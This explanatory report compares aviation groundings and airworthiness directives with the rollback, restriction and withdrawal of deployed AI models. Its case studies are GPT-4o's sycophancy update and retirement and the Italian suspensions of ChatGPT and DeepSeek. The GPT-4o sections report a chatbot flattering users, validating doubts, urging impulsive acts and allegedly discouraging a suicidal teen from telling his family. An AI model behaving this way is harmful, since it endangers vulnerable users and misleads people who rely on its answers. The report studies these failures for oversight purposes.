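# Recalling, rolling back or restricting deployed AI models: the comparison with aircraft groundings

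## How aviation regulators order fixes and groundings

Civil aviation has had a procedure for dealing with dangerous aircraft for decades. Its regulators can order a repair to every aircraft of a given design, limit how airlines fly it, or forbid it to fly. There is no common procedure for changing or switching off a dangerous AI model that has been deployed, meaning that people already use it through a chat application, inside another company's software or as a copy on their own machines. The most popular deployed models have hundreds of millions of users. Companies, national regulators and governments have all taken models out of use since 2022, but under very different powers.

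The two regulators that matter most here are the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). They act mainly through airworthiness directives, which are legally binding orders to inspect, repair, modify or limit the use of every aircraft, engine or part of a given design.

### From a fault report to a binding order

EASA's *What are Airworthiness Directives?* describes how the process usually starts. An airline reports a problem to the type certificate holder, the company that developed the aircraft and holds its design approval. The holder investigates and, if the problem could recur on other aircraft, informs the agency and suggests a remedy. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* lists the holder's legal duties in the United States: to notify the agency of any failure, malfunction or defect it learns of, to develop design changes that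 correct an unsafe condition, and to build the correction into future production. In Europe, the holder must also give the regulator an analysis. EASA's written procedure, *Continuing airworthiness of type design (CAP)* (2024), requires the holder to state whether it thinks the condition is unsafe, what caused it, what it proposes to do, and why that would allow safe operation.

Most of the evidence against a design comes from the company that sells it. That company might play down its own faults, and the main protection against this is that regulators also receive information from others. European airlines and maintenance firms must report to the authorities and the certificate holder at the same time. Accident investigators can send EASA safety recommendations, and the agency also assesses information from people who have no duty to report.

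The regulator must next find an unsafe condition. Under section 39.5 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *Airworthiness Directives*), the FAA issues a directive when it finds that a product has an unsafe condition and that other products "of the same type design" are likely to have or develop it. EASA applies the same two criteria. The second criterion is why a defect in one aeroplane can lead to an order covering a whole fleet. A crack left by one careless repair would normally not meet it. Neither criterion requires an accident, an injury or a proven cause.

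At the FAA, a Corrective Action Review Board evaluates the potential danger. At EASA, a project certification manager does this, working closely with the certificate holder, and can refer disputed cases to internal safety boards. In one case, CBS News described a fault that could make the automated flight guidance disengage during an aborted landing, in *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets*. The FAA concluded that the 737 software issue was not a safety hazard, as Johnsson (2026) reported in *FAA finds Boeing 737 software issue isn’t a safety hazard*.

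The form of the order depends on how long the regulator thinks it can wait. The FAA usually publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and then issues the final directive. If the danger is imminent, it can skip the notice. An emergency directive goes straight to the registered owners and operators and takes effect at once, and the FAA takes comments afterwards. EASA considers an emergency directive appropriate if operators must carry out the first inspection within 25 flight hours, 25 flights or 30 days. For deadlines up to twice as long, it can issue a final directive without consulting anyone first.

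The certificate holder, not the regulator, designs the repair. EASA asks the holder to propose one, and once the agency has approved it, the holder sends the instructions to the owners. This process requires a company with the design data and the engineers to use it. For an "orphan" aircraft, whose certificate holder no longer exists, the agency may only be able to ground the fleet.

The owner or operator is then responsible for complying with the directive. Under sections 39.7 and 39.9 of the eCFR rules, anyone who operates a product in breach of a directive violates the law, and each flight is a separate violation. The directive still applies if the product has been modified. However, an owner may propose another remedy or timetable, which the FAA can approve if it offers an acceptable level of safety. The owner can also usually fly the aircraft to a repair facility, though this sometimes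 requires a special permit.

Aircraft are registered all over the world, so the regulator responsible for a design issues the directive, and the countries where the aircraft are registered make sure that operators obey it. Within Europe, EASA writes the directives and the member states enforce them. If the designer is foreign, a directive from its home authority applies in Europe automatically unless EASA decides otherwise.

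The last step, returning an aircraft to service, usually requires no new ruling. The directive already specifies the required work, and the aircraft may fly again once mechanics have completed it. A grounding is harder to end when there is no known fix, because the regulator must first decide what would make the aircraft type safe.

### From inspections to groundings

Regulators can take several measures short of an order. EASA can publish a safety information bulletin, which warns the industry without requiring it to act. It can also let a manufacturer run a monitored repair campaign, if the campaign keeps the unsafe condition under control.

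The lightest binding measure is often an inspection, because an aircraft that passes returns to service unchanged. An operating limit, often imposed by amending the flight manual, restricts what crews may do with the aircraft but doesn't change the aircraft itself. Replacing software or a part keeps the aircraft out of service during the work, which may take an hour or several weeks, and structural modifications can take longer. The most restrictive measure is a grounding, an order that aircraft of a given type may not fly until they meet stated conditions. EASA calls groundings "extremely rare" and explains that one may be the only possible action when no corrective measure is available in a short time. The decision to ground a type therefore depends as much on the lack of a quick fix as on the size of the danger. In the best-known recent case, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing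 737 MAX in 2019 after two fatal crashes. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, with revised flight-control software.

A regulator can also limit how an aircraft is operated until a repair is available. In 2021 the FAA addressed an unsafe condition on Airbus aircraft through an amendment to the flight manual on aborting take-off in certain cases. By the following year Airbus had new flight-computer software that addressed the condition, and in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2022) the FAA ordered airlines to replace the computers and remove the amendment.

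### The Airbus A320 order of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose pitched down without a command from the pilots. The autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigators, BEA. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and diverted to Tampa. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026) reports minor injuries to 18 passengers and four flight attendants.

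The suspected cause was the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which helps move the control surfaces on the tail and wings. The aircraft carries two, and the event probably occurred during a switchover between them, according to the French notice. Airbus tested possible explanations on a simulator coupled to real aircraft components. It ruled out all but one, according to *Single Event Upset*, an article from SIDC, the Belgian space-weather centre. The remaining explanation was that a high-energy particle had struck the electronics and flipped a bit, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data critical to the flight controls.

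The solar part of that explanation is doubtful. SIDC found no solar particle event in progress at the time and considers a cosmic ray from elsewhere more likely. Three passengers have since sued JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, the maker of the computers. According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, their lawyers point out that the French investigators mentioned a switchover and did not list radiation as a likely cause. As of January 2026, the American investigators had only called the computer's software design a possible contributing factor. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the original emergency order in July, uses much the same words about the computer's malfunction.

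The regulators acted before they had an answer. On 28 November, 29 days after the flight, Airbus sent an alert to operators, and EASA and the FAA both made it binding the same day. The FAA explained in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) that the malfunction could lead to an elevator movement violent enough to exceed the aircraft's structural limits, with the loss of continued safe flight and landing. Because of that risk, the agency considered it impracticable to take public comments first and accepted them until February 2026 instead. Nobody had suffered more than a minor injury, but this one event met the unsafe-condition test because the same fault might do more harm on another flight.

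The EASA order required airlines to replace or modify each affected computer before the aircraft's next flight after 29 November. For American operators, the requirement took effect when they received the FAA's version, issued on 28 November. An aircraft could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work.

The fault concerned one software standard, L104, and the remedy was to return to the previous one, L103+. Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) let airlines either load the earlier software into the existing computer or replace the computer with one that already had it. Airbus allowed three working hours. ch-aviation, a trade news service, described the software fix as essentially the reversal of a recent update. EASA was sending airlines back to software it had already accepted as the fix for a different problem. Its *AD 2022-0028*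 (2022) had named L103+ as a serviceable standard more than three years earlier.

Around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, about half of the A320 family in service. The FAA counted 2,007 aircraft of the models concerned on the US register, of which about 550 might need the work. It estimated labour at $255 per aircraft, or $140,250 for all 550, and had no figure for parts. The estimate excludes the cost of cancelled flights, and the order fell on the Thanksgiving weekend, when American airports are at their busiest. The National (2025) reported early industry estimates that about two thirds of the affected jets would need only a brief stop to reload the software, while hundreds might need new hardware and weeks out of service. But on 1 December, three days after the alert, Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still awaited modification.

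That figure leaves out the weekend's difficulties, which are described in Aaj TV's *Airbus narrows software crisis as airlines ride out A320 recall* (2025). Mechanics had to carry a device called a data loader into each cockpit and connect it by cable, a precaution against cyberattacks, and at least one large airline did not have enough of the devices. A more basic problem was that Airbus did not know in real time which aircraft were running which software. Its first alert came without serial numbers, and engineers spent about a day working out which jets it concerned. Some older aircraft needed a new computer, though fewer than the 1,000 initially estimated. The Colombian airline Avianca stopped taking bookings for dates up to 8 December.

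Whether this was a grounding depends on how strictly one uses the word. Aaj TV called it effectively a temporary grounding, while ch-aviation said the aircraft types "have not been grounded", since any A320 with a sound computer could keep flying. ch-aviation's description is more exact, because the order stopped only aircraft with a particular software version and released each one as soon as that version was removed.

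EASA ordered the return to L103+ before consulting the public. In April 2026 it opened a two-week consultation on a replacement directive. The version it issued in July, about seven months after the emergency, keeps the ban on L104 but lets airlines move to newer software by installing later computers that Airbus has approved.

### What a deployed language model consists of

The A320 order is the aviation measure most similar to an AI company rolling back a chatbot update. The company's task is physically simpler because the model runs in data centres, so nobody has to visit the users. But a fault or its fix can be in more places than on an aircraft.

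A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training has adjusted and that determine how the model responds to a given text. Nobody can delete a dangerous behavior from them as a programmer would delete a line of code, so a developer has to train the model further or substitute another set of weights. The operator usually also places a system prompt before the user's text, with standing instructions on such matters as tone, forbidden subjects and the tools the model may use. The system prompt is ordinary text that the operator can rewrite in an afternoon, but the model may not follow it reliably.

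Many developers add safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as dangerous. These classifiers can block harmless questions or let through a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards. People and programs reach the model through an interface, which can be an app, a website, or a connection that other companies' programs use to send requests. The operator uses the interface to control who may use the model, from which countries, and whether the model can search the web or run code.

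A fault in one part of an AI system can sometimes be addressed in another. If the weights contain knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, a developer can try to block dangerous outputs with a classifier while it trains a better version. It can also disable one function and leave the rest running. When the developer hosts the model, everyone on a given version uses the same weights, so a flaw that one user discovers probably affects them all, and the second half of the aviation test would usually be met. But if a developer publishes the weights for download, whoever runs a copy chooses the system prompt, classifiers and interface, or does without them.

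### Rollback, restriction, withdrawal and recall

News reports use "recall", "ban" and "suspension" for quite different events, and it helps to keep four measures apart.

A rollback replaces the current version of a model with an earlier one. Users keep the service but lose the new version's improvements. A rollback works only if the developer has kept the earlier version and that version is free of the fault, as L103+ was.

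A restricted model stays in use, but the developer or a regulator limits what it can do, who can use it, where and for what purposes. For example, they might switch off image generation or close the service to children. The aviation counterpart is an operating limit.

Withdrawal ends the supply of a model to new users or on a particular market, while recall takes back or disables the model for people who already have it. Withdrawing a toaster removes it from shops, whereas a recall covers the toasters already in people's kitchens. With a hosted model, the company can do both at once by shutting off access, because users never had a copy. If the weights have been published, the developer can withdraw the model by taking down the download page, but every existing copy will go on working.

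In a 2023 paper, Tartaro made an early case for recalling AI systems, drawing on incidents such as Galactica, a language model for scientists that Meta launched in November 2022. Galactica invented references and encyclopaedia articles, and Meta took it down after three days of criticism. Tartaro uses "recall" for any action that prevents people from using a faulty system, temporarily or permanently, so the term includes withdrawal. A system that violates the norms of its field, as Galactica did with its fake citations, would qualify even if it had injured nobody, whereas aviation regulators need an unsafe condition. Tartaro still treats recall as a last resort, for systems that cross ethical or legal boundaries despite their developers' efforts to prevent it.

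## GPT-4o: a rollback, a reversed removal and a retirement, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI has withdrawn a version of its GPT-4o model three times, each time without an order from a regulator. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update within days because the updated model flattered users. In August, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it after protests. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, while families were suing the company over deaths they linked to the chatbot.

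### How an update came to flatter users

OpenAI keeps training its models after release. By the end of April 2025 it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of OpenAI's two post-mortems, explains how the company makes an update. Engineers take a base model and train it on examples of ideal answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and popularity with users, and the weight given to each affects how the finished model behaves.

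The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory and more recent data. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the signal is useful, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

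Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from a few days earlier, had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The two explanations are compatible, but OpenAI called the fuller one an early assessment and gave no measurements that outsiders could use to check it.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do, but also included questions about suicide and health. OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how two groups respond to two versions, and those users seemed to like it. None of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy. Anthropic, a competitor, had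 developed such a test in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

OpenAI wrote that some of its expert testers, who chat with each new model at length to judge how it behaves, thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a different account, in which the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the version, known internally as HH, too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy. If this account is right, OpenAI knew about the sycophancy before it released the update, and its post-mortem understates this.

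OpenAI released it anyway. The company said it had weighed the testers' subjective impressions against good test results and positive signals from users, and had made "the wrong call". Four employees told the Times that users in the trial were also more likely to return to HH every day, a figure that managers watched closely. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and the user trial over the testers. Under OpenAI's rules at the time, a bad personality was not a formal reason to stop a launch.

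### The rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was praising them absurdly. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. Another asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people who had ever lived. ChatGPT replied that they might be closer to that than they realised, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*.

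By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the update's effect without changing the model's weights. On Monday 28 April it started returning all users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. The product had 500 million weekly users, and about four days passed between the update's full release and its full rollback.

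The version that OpenAI restored, a late-March update known internally as GG, had a milder form of the same fault. OpenAI's statement described it as having "more balanced" behavior, but its CEO, Sam Altman, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, which would include GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Wu notes that an older version, a GPT-4o snapshot from November 2024, was still available to outside developers in 2026. For the A320, EASA had judged L103+ acceptable, but OpenAI decided for itself whether GG was good enough while also wanting to keep its improvements.

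OpenAI promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics looked good, and to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, give hands-on testing more weight, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. These are sensible commitments, and the first addresses the cause of the April mistake. But they were promises to customers, which OpenAI could drop or reinterpret without anyone's permission.

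Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's monitoring could catch a fault before users did. According to its *Model Release Notes*, in June 2025 the company rolled back a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it. Automated tools had detected an increase in flagged content. Such tools can catch faults that a content filter recognises, but excessive agreement is harder to detect because a single flattering answer may look harmless.

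### Removed on 7 August, restored within days

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. Old conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that people using the chat application had no transition period, although other companies' programs kept their access through the application programming interface (API).

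OpenAI removed GPT-4o because it wanted to replace a confusing menu of models with a system that chose one automatically. It did not present the removal as a safety measure, but there were already safety reasons to move people off the model. The week before, OpenAI had acknowledged in a post quoted by Willison that the model sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". Later that year, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared GPT-4o with GPT-5. They found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

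Users were furious, and on 8 August Altman announced that subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan would get GPT-4o back. Four days later he made it available by default to all paying users and promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, as reported in VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. People on the free plan stayed on GPT-5.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts that carried the hashtag #Keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to the model and about 13% described depending on it for work, with some overlap. The first group often wrote as if a particular person had died. One user had named the chatbot Rui and insisted that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Users in the second group had spent months learning how to prompt the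 model and had built their work around its answers. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English reactions, quotes a Japanese user who had "cried all morning" and an English-speaking user who complained that the new version contradicted itself.

Lai then tested whether posts that described the change as a loss of choice were more likely to protest in the language of rights and consent. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also used that language, compared with 14.9% of the others. The share was 51.6% among posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", though there were only 31 of these. Expressions of grief showed no such pattern. The sample came from 381 accounts that chose to post under a protest hashtag, so the percentages do not describe ChatGPT users in general, but they do suggest that part of the anger was about how OpenAI removed the model. Lai recommends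 ways to make a model's retirement easier on users, such as archives, optional access to old versions, or a means of carrying parts of a relationship over to a new model. A regulator ordering an immediate withdrawal would have trouble providing these.

OpenAI next tried restricting GPT-4o. In September 2025 it began sending some sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. Wu reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the switch could happen in the middle of a chat. GPT-4o remained available for most purposes, but not for the conversations OpenAI thought it handled worst. Those conversations mattered most to users who valued the model as a confidant, and the rerouting became another of their grievances.

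OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the outcome. According to To Vima, people inside the company credited GPT-4o with large increases in daily users in 2024 and 2025. In October 2025 Turley told all employees that OpenAI was under the greatest competitive pressure it had ever faced and that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This doesn't prove that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for commercial reasons, since the protests alone would explain the decision. An aircraft's type certificate holder can have a similar conflict of interest, but a regulator oversees it.

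### The retirement of February 2026

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The 15 days' notice is hard to reconcile with Altman's promise. A few months later, the company gave users of other old models more notice, with 90 days for o3 and 30 for GPT-4.5.

OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because it had improved the personality of its newer models and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. To Vima calculated that this could mean hundreds of thousands of people. The 0.1% is also too low as a measure of demand, because it is a share of all users, while only paying users could select GPT-4o, and they had to find it in a submenu for every new chat. OpenAI did not publish the share among subscribers.

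People briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials gave another reason in internal meetings. OpenAI had found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move users to safer models. Altman had hinted at this in a public question session in October, when he said that the model was harming some users and that paying adults would keep it for the time being. The January announcement did not mention harm. It gave GPT-4o's users, and companies that had built products on it, an explanation about popularity. An aviation regulator that withdraws a product has to name the unsafe condition, so owners can judge whether their other aircraft might share it.

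The withdrawal was also partial. OpenAI let business and education customers keep GPT-4o until 3 April inside Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, although on 17 February OpenAI removed the API version that tracked the one in ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some people who feared losing the model built their own replacements. Willison had predicted in August that determined users might move to other chat services that reached GPT-4o through the API. Anyone who did so would presumably also have avoided the rerouting of sensitive conversations.

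More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the retirement. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt and that removing it was "evil". Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, feared that losing the model could lead some users to suicide. Others objected to the date, the day before Valentine's Day, because some users considered themselves to be in a romantic relationship with the model.

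Wu collected 61,846 posts with the protest hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, written in 38 languages, and found that activity peaked around the retirement. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, about 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Alternatives to the model were the main subject of just 2.3% of the posts that could be classified. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, a small fraction of the 0.1%. Wu classified them using GPT-4o mini, a smaller model in the same family as GPT-4o.

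It isn't clear how much weight such protests should have in a safety decision. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of successive GPT models, suggests reading them as grief over a broken attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. It also cites a researcher who regards the attachment as a safety concern in itself, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. On that view, the loudest protests would come from users of the models that most need withdrawing. The argument has some force, but it doesn't answer every objection to withdrawal. A designer whose method stopped working overnight has suffered a practical loss, and a person who relied on the chatbot in a crisis may be in danger when it disappears, whether or not the reliance was healthy. Neither Lai nor Wu measured users' health afterwards, so the size of the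 harm from withdrawal is unknown.

### The lawsuits

The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a California teenager who signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork. In March 2025 he began talking to it about suicide, and he died in April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued in August 2025, and OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

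By early February 2026 a California judge had decided to consolidate 13 lawsuits against OpenAI involving users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. One plaintiff, whose son died by suicide, alleges that GPT-4o coached him towards it. Dupré (2026), in *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths*, described the model as central to the litigation. The plaintiffs' lawyers credited the lawsuits with pushing OpenAI to retire GPT-4o but complained that the company had waited too long.

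These are allegations, and it is hard to estimate from them how dangerous GPT-4o was compared with other models. The Human Line Project, a support group, has compiled 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots and says most involve GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was the default in the world's most popular chatbot for well over a year, so it would probably account for many of the cases even if it were no worse than its rivals. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Nobody outside OpenAI could say how many would have had a crisis without using ChatGPT.

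Litigation continued after the retirement. In a statement on the retirement, the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the plaintiffs, said that the families "deserve accountability" and would continue in court. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reports that a man with bipolar disorder sued in July 2026 over a suicide attempt, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged his manic thinking. On 14 October, eight months after GPT-4o was removed from ChatGPT, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits with claims that go well beyond this one model, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

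### What a regulator could have known

No authority supervised GPT-4o the way the FAA supervises an aircraft design. A hypothetical regulator relying on what OpenAI and its users made public would usually have known less than the company, especially before release.

| Date | Public information | Known only inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March 2025 | A release note calling the updated model "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative" | That month, executives received emails from users who thought ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had |
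| 25 April 2025 | A release note mentioning "subtle changes" to the model's responses | The testers' doubts and the results of the user trial |
| 27 April 2025 | Users' complaints and screenshots | The company's usage data and its decision to reverse the update |
| 2 May 2025 | Both post-mortems, including the lack of a sycophancy test | The reason for going back no further than March |
| 29 January 2026 | The date of retirement and the 0.1% figure | Officials' view that the harm was difficult to contain |

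On 25 April a regulator would have had no grounds for an order. By 27 April it would have had hundreds of strange conversations as evidence and good reason to think that every user had the same faulty version. But it would still have needed time to establish how serious the fault was, so it could hardly have issued an order before OpenAI began the rollback on 28 April.

The five weeks or so before that are more troubling. OpenAI's executives had the emails, and Altman had asked colleagues to look into them. Aviation rules would require a certificate holder to report a defect once it learned of one, but OpenAI could have argued that odd emails were not a defect. It also lacked the data to settle the question, because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or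 distress. A regulator with full access to OpenAI's records in March would have found the warning but no count of how many people it applied to.

After 2 May there was enough public information to act on. It showed that OpenAI had released the update without a sycophancy test, and Altman's remark implied that the restored version was sycophantic too. A regulator could have demanded test results for that version. By 30 July, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* had identified areas that might need further scrutiny. OpenAI kept GPT-4o as the default until it launched GPT-5 the following week, and most of what had happened inside the company became public only with the Times investigation in November.

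Even a willing regulator would have had trouble writing the order. EASA could tell airlines to remove L104 because every affected computer carried that software standard, but ChatGPT users saw only the name "GPT-4o", which covered HH, GG and the versions before them. The release notes would not have helped much, since OpenAI wrote there in August 2024 that it would like to say exactly how an updated model's answers differed, but that working out how was still a research problem. OpenAI could also change a model by accident. On 10 January 2026 it reduced the time that GPT-5.2 spent on hard questions at one setting, and it did not restore the previous level until 4 February.

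## National suspensions and blocks: ChatGPT in Italy, DeepSeek and Grok

No authority supervised GPT-4o as a product, but privacy and internet regulators have had some power over chatbots from the start. Since 2023 they have used it to suspend ChatGPT in Italy, DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea, and Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia. A Turkish court has also blocked some of Grok's posts. Most of the suspensions ended within weeks, and none was based on a test of what the model could do.

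### ChatGPT in Italy, March and April 2023

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which had applied since 2018. Article 58(2)(f) lets a national authority limit or ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently.

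The order had four grounds, which Liguori and Foco (2023) summarise in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*. OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data, and it had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models. ChatGPT's statements about people were sometimes false. OpenAI's terms required users to be at least 13, but the service didn't check their age. The Garante could have established most of this by reading OpenAI's published terms and trying the chatbot, and it didn't have to show that anyone had been harmed.

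The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to report what it was doing to comply. The Garante's president issued it alone as an emergency measure, and the full panel ratified it on 8 April. Formally, it restricted only the use of data, but a chatbot cannot answer a question without processing what the user has typed, so in practice it was a suspension. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder (2023), and the company blocked users in Italy.

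OpenAI's managers met the panel by video on 5 April and asked for the order to be lifted. On 11 April the Garante set out nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*. OpenAI had to meet the first seven by 30 April to get the service back:

- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training, addressed to everyone whose data it had collected and not only to users;
- let those people object to that use;
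- let them have false statements about them corrected or, if that was technically impossible, have their data erased;
- show users the privacy notice before they registered, or when they first returned;
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead;
- let users object to training on their conversations, if it chose legitimate interest;
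- ask every user in Italy to declare their age, and turn away those under 18.

OpenAI could meet the other two requirements after the service resumed. It had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and submit a plan by 31 May for a stricter age check that would start by the end of September.

ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 29 days after the order and two days before the deadline. A spokesman said OpenAI had "met or clarified the issues", according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023). The Garante welcomed the changes but continued its investigation.

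None of the nine conditions required OpenAI to retrain the model. Nearly all concerned notices, forms and the registration page, which a company can change in a few weeks. The exception dealt with false statements about people, which came from the model itself. The Garante accepted that correcting them might be impossible and allowed erasure instead, but didn't specify how a company would erase a person from trained weights. The service returned to Italian users with better notices and forms and an age question that a child could answer untruthfully, but the model could still make false statements about them.

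### The fine and the Rome judgment

The investigation ended in November 2024 with a €15 million fine, the first under the GDPR for generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). The Garante found that OpenAI had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, had not reported the March 2023 leak to the regulator, and had not run the media campaign as ordered. It also found fault with the company's privacy notices and lack of age checks, and ordered a new six-month media campaign.

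The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. For cross-border data processing, the GDPR makes a company answer mainly to the authority in the member state where it has its main European office. OpenAI had no such office when ChatGPT came out, so every national authority could act against it. It incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and the Irish authority recognised this as OpenAI's European establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante had lawfully opened its formal proceedings a few weeks earlier, but the court held that it should have passed the case to the Irish authority after that recognition.

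The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations that were complete before that date, and that it had sent Ireland the evidence on the continuing ones. The court found no legal basis for this distinction, which PPC Land (2026) explains would have required a judge to examine the merits of a case to decide which authority could investigate it. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI's training broke European privacy law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports one fine, which is no longer in force.

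The judgment limits what a national authority can do now, though it did not concern the 2023 suspension, which the Garante ordered when it clearly had the power. If a company has a European headquarters, authorities in other countries can take urgent measures only on their own territory and for up to three months, under Article 66 of the GDPR. The 2023 suspension, an emergency order based on a short inquiry, changed OpenAI's practices in four weeks. The reasoned decision that followed took another year and a half and then failed in court.

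### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023, became famous in January 2025 when its R1 model appeared to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Its chatbot app topped the US App Store within days. On 28 January the Garante asked the company what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China.

The company replied that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and was not subject to the GDPR. The Garante checked and found that the app was gone, but the website still worked and registered users could log in (*Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*). On 30 January, two days after its first question, the Garante banned DeepSeek from processing the data of people in Italy.

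Much of the evidence came from DeepSeek's privacy policy, which was available only in English and did not give a legal basis for each use of data. The policy also stated that the company kept the data in China, which the Garante considered a breach of the GDPR's security rules. The company had also failed to appoint a representative in the EU or to answer the main questions.

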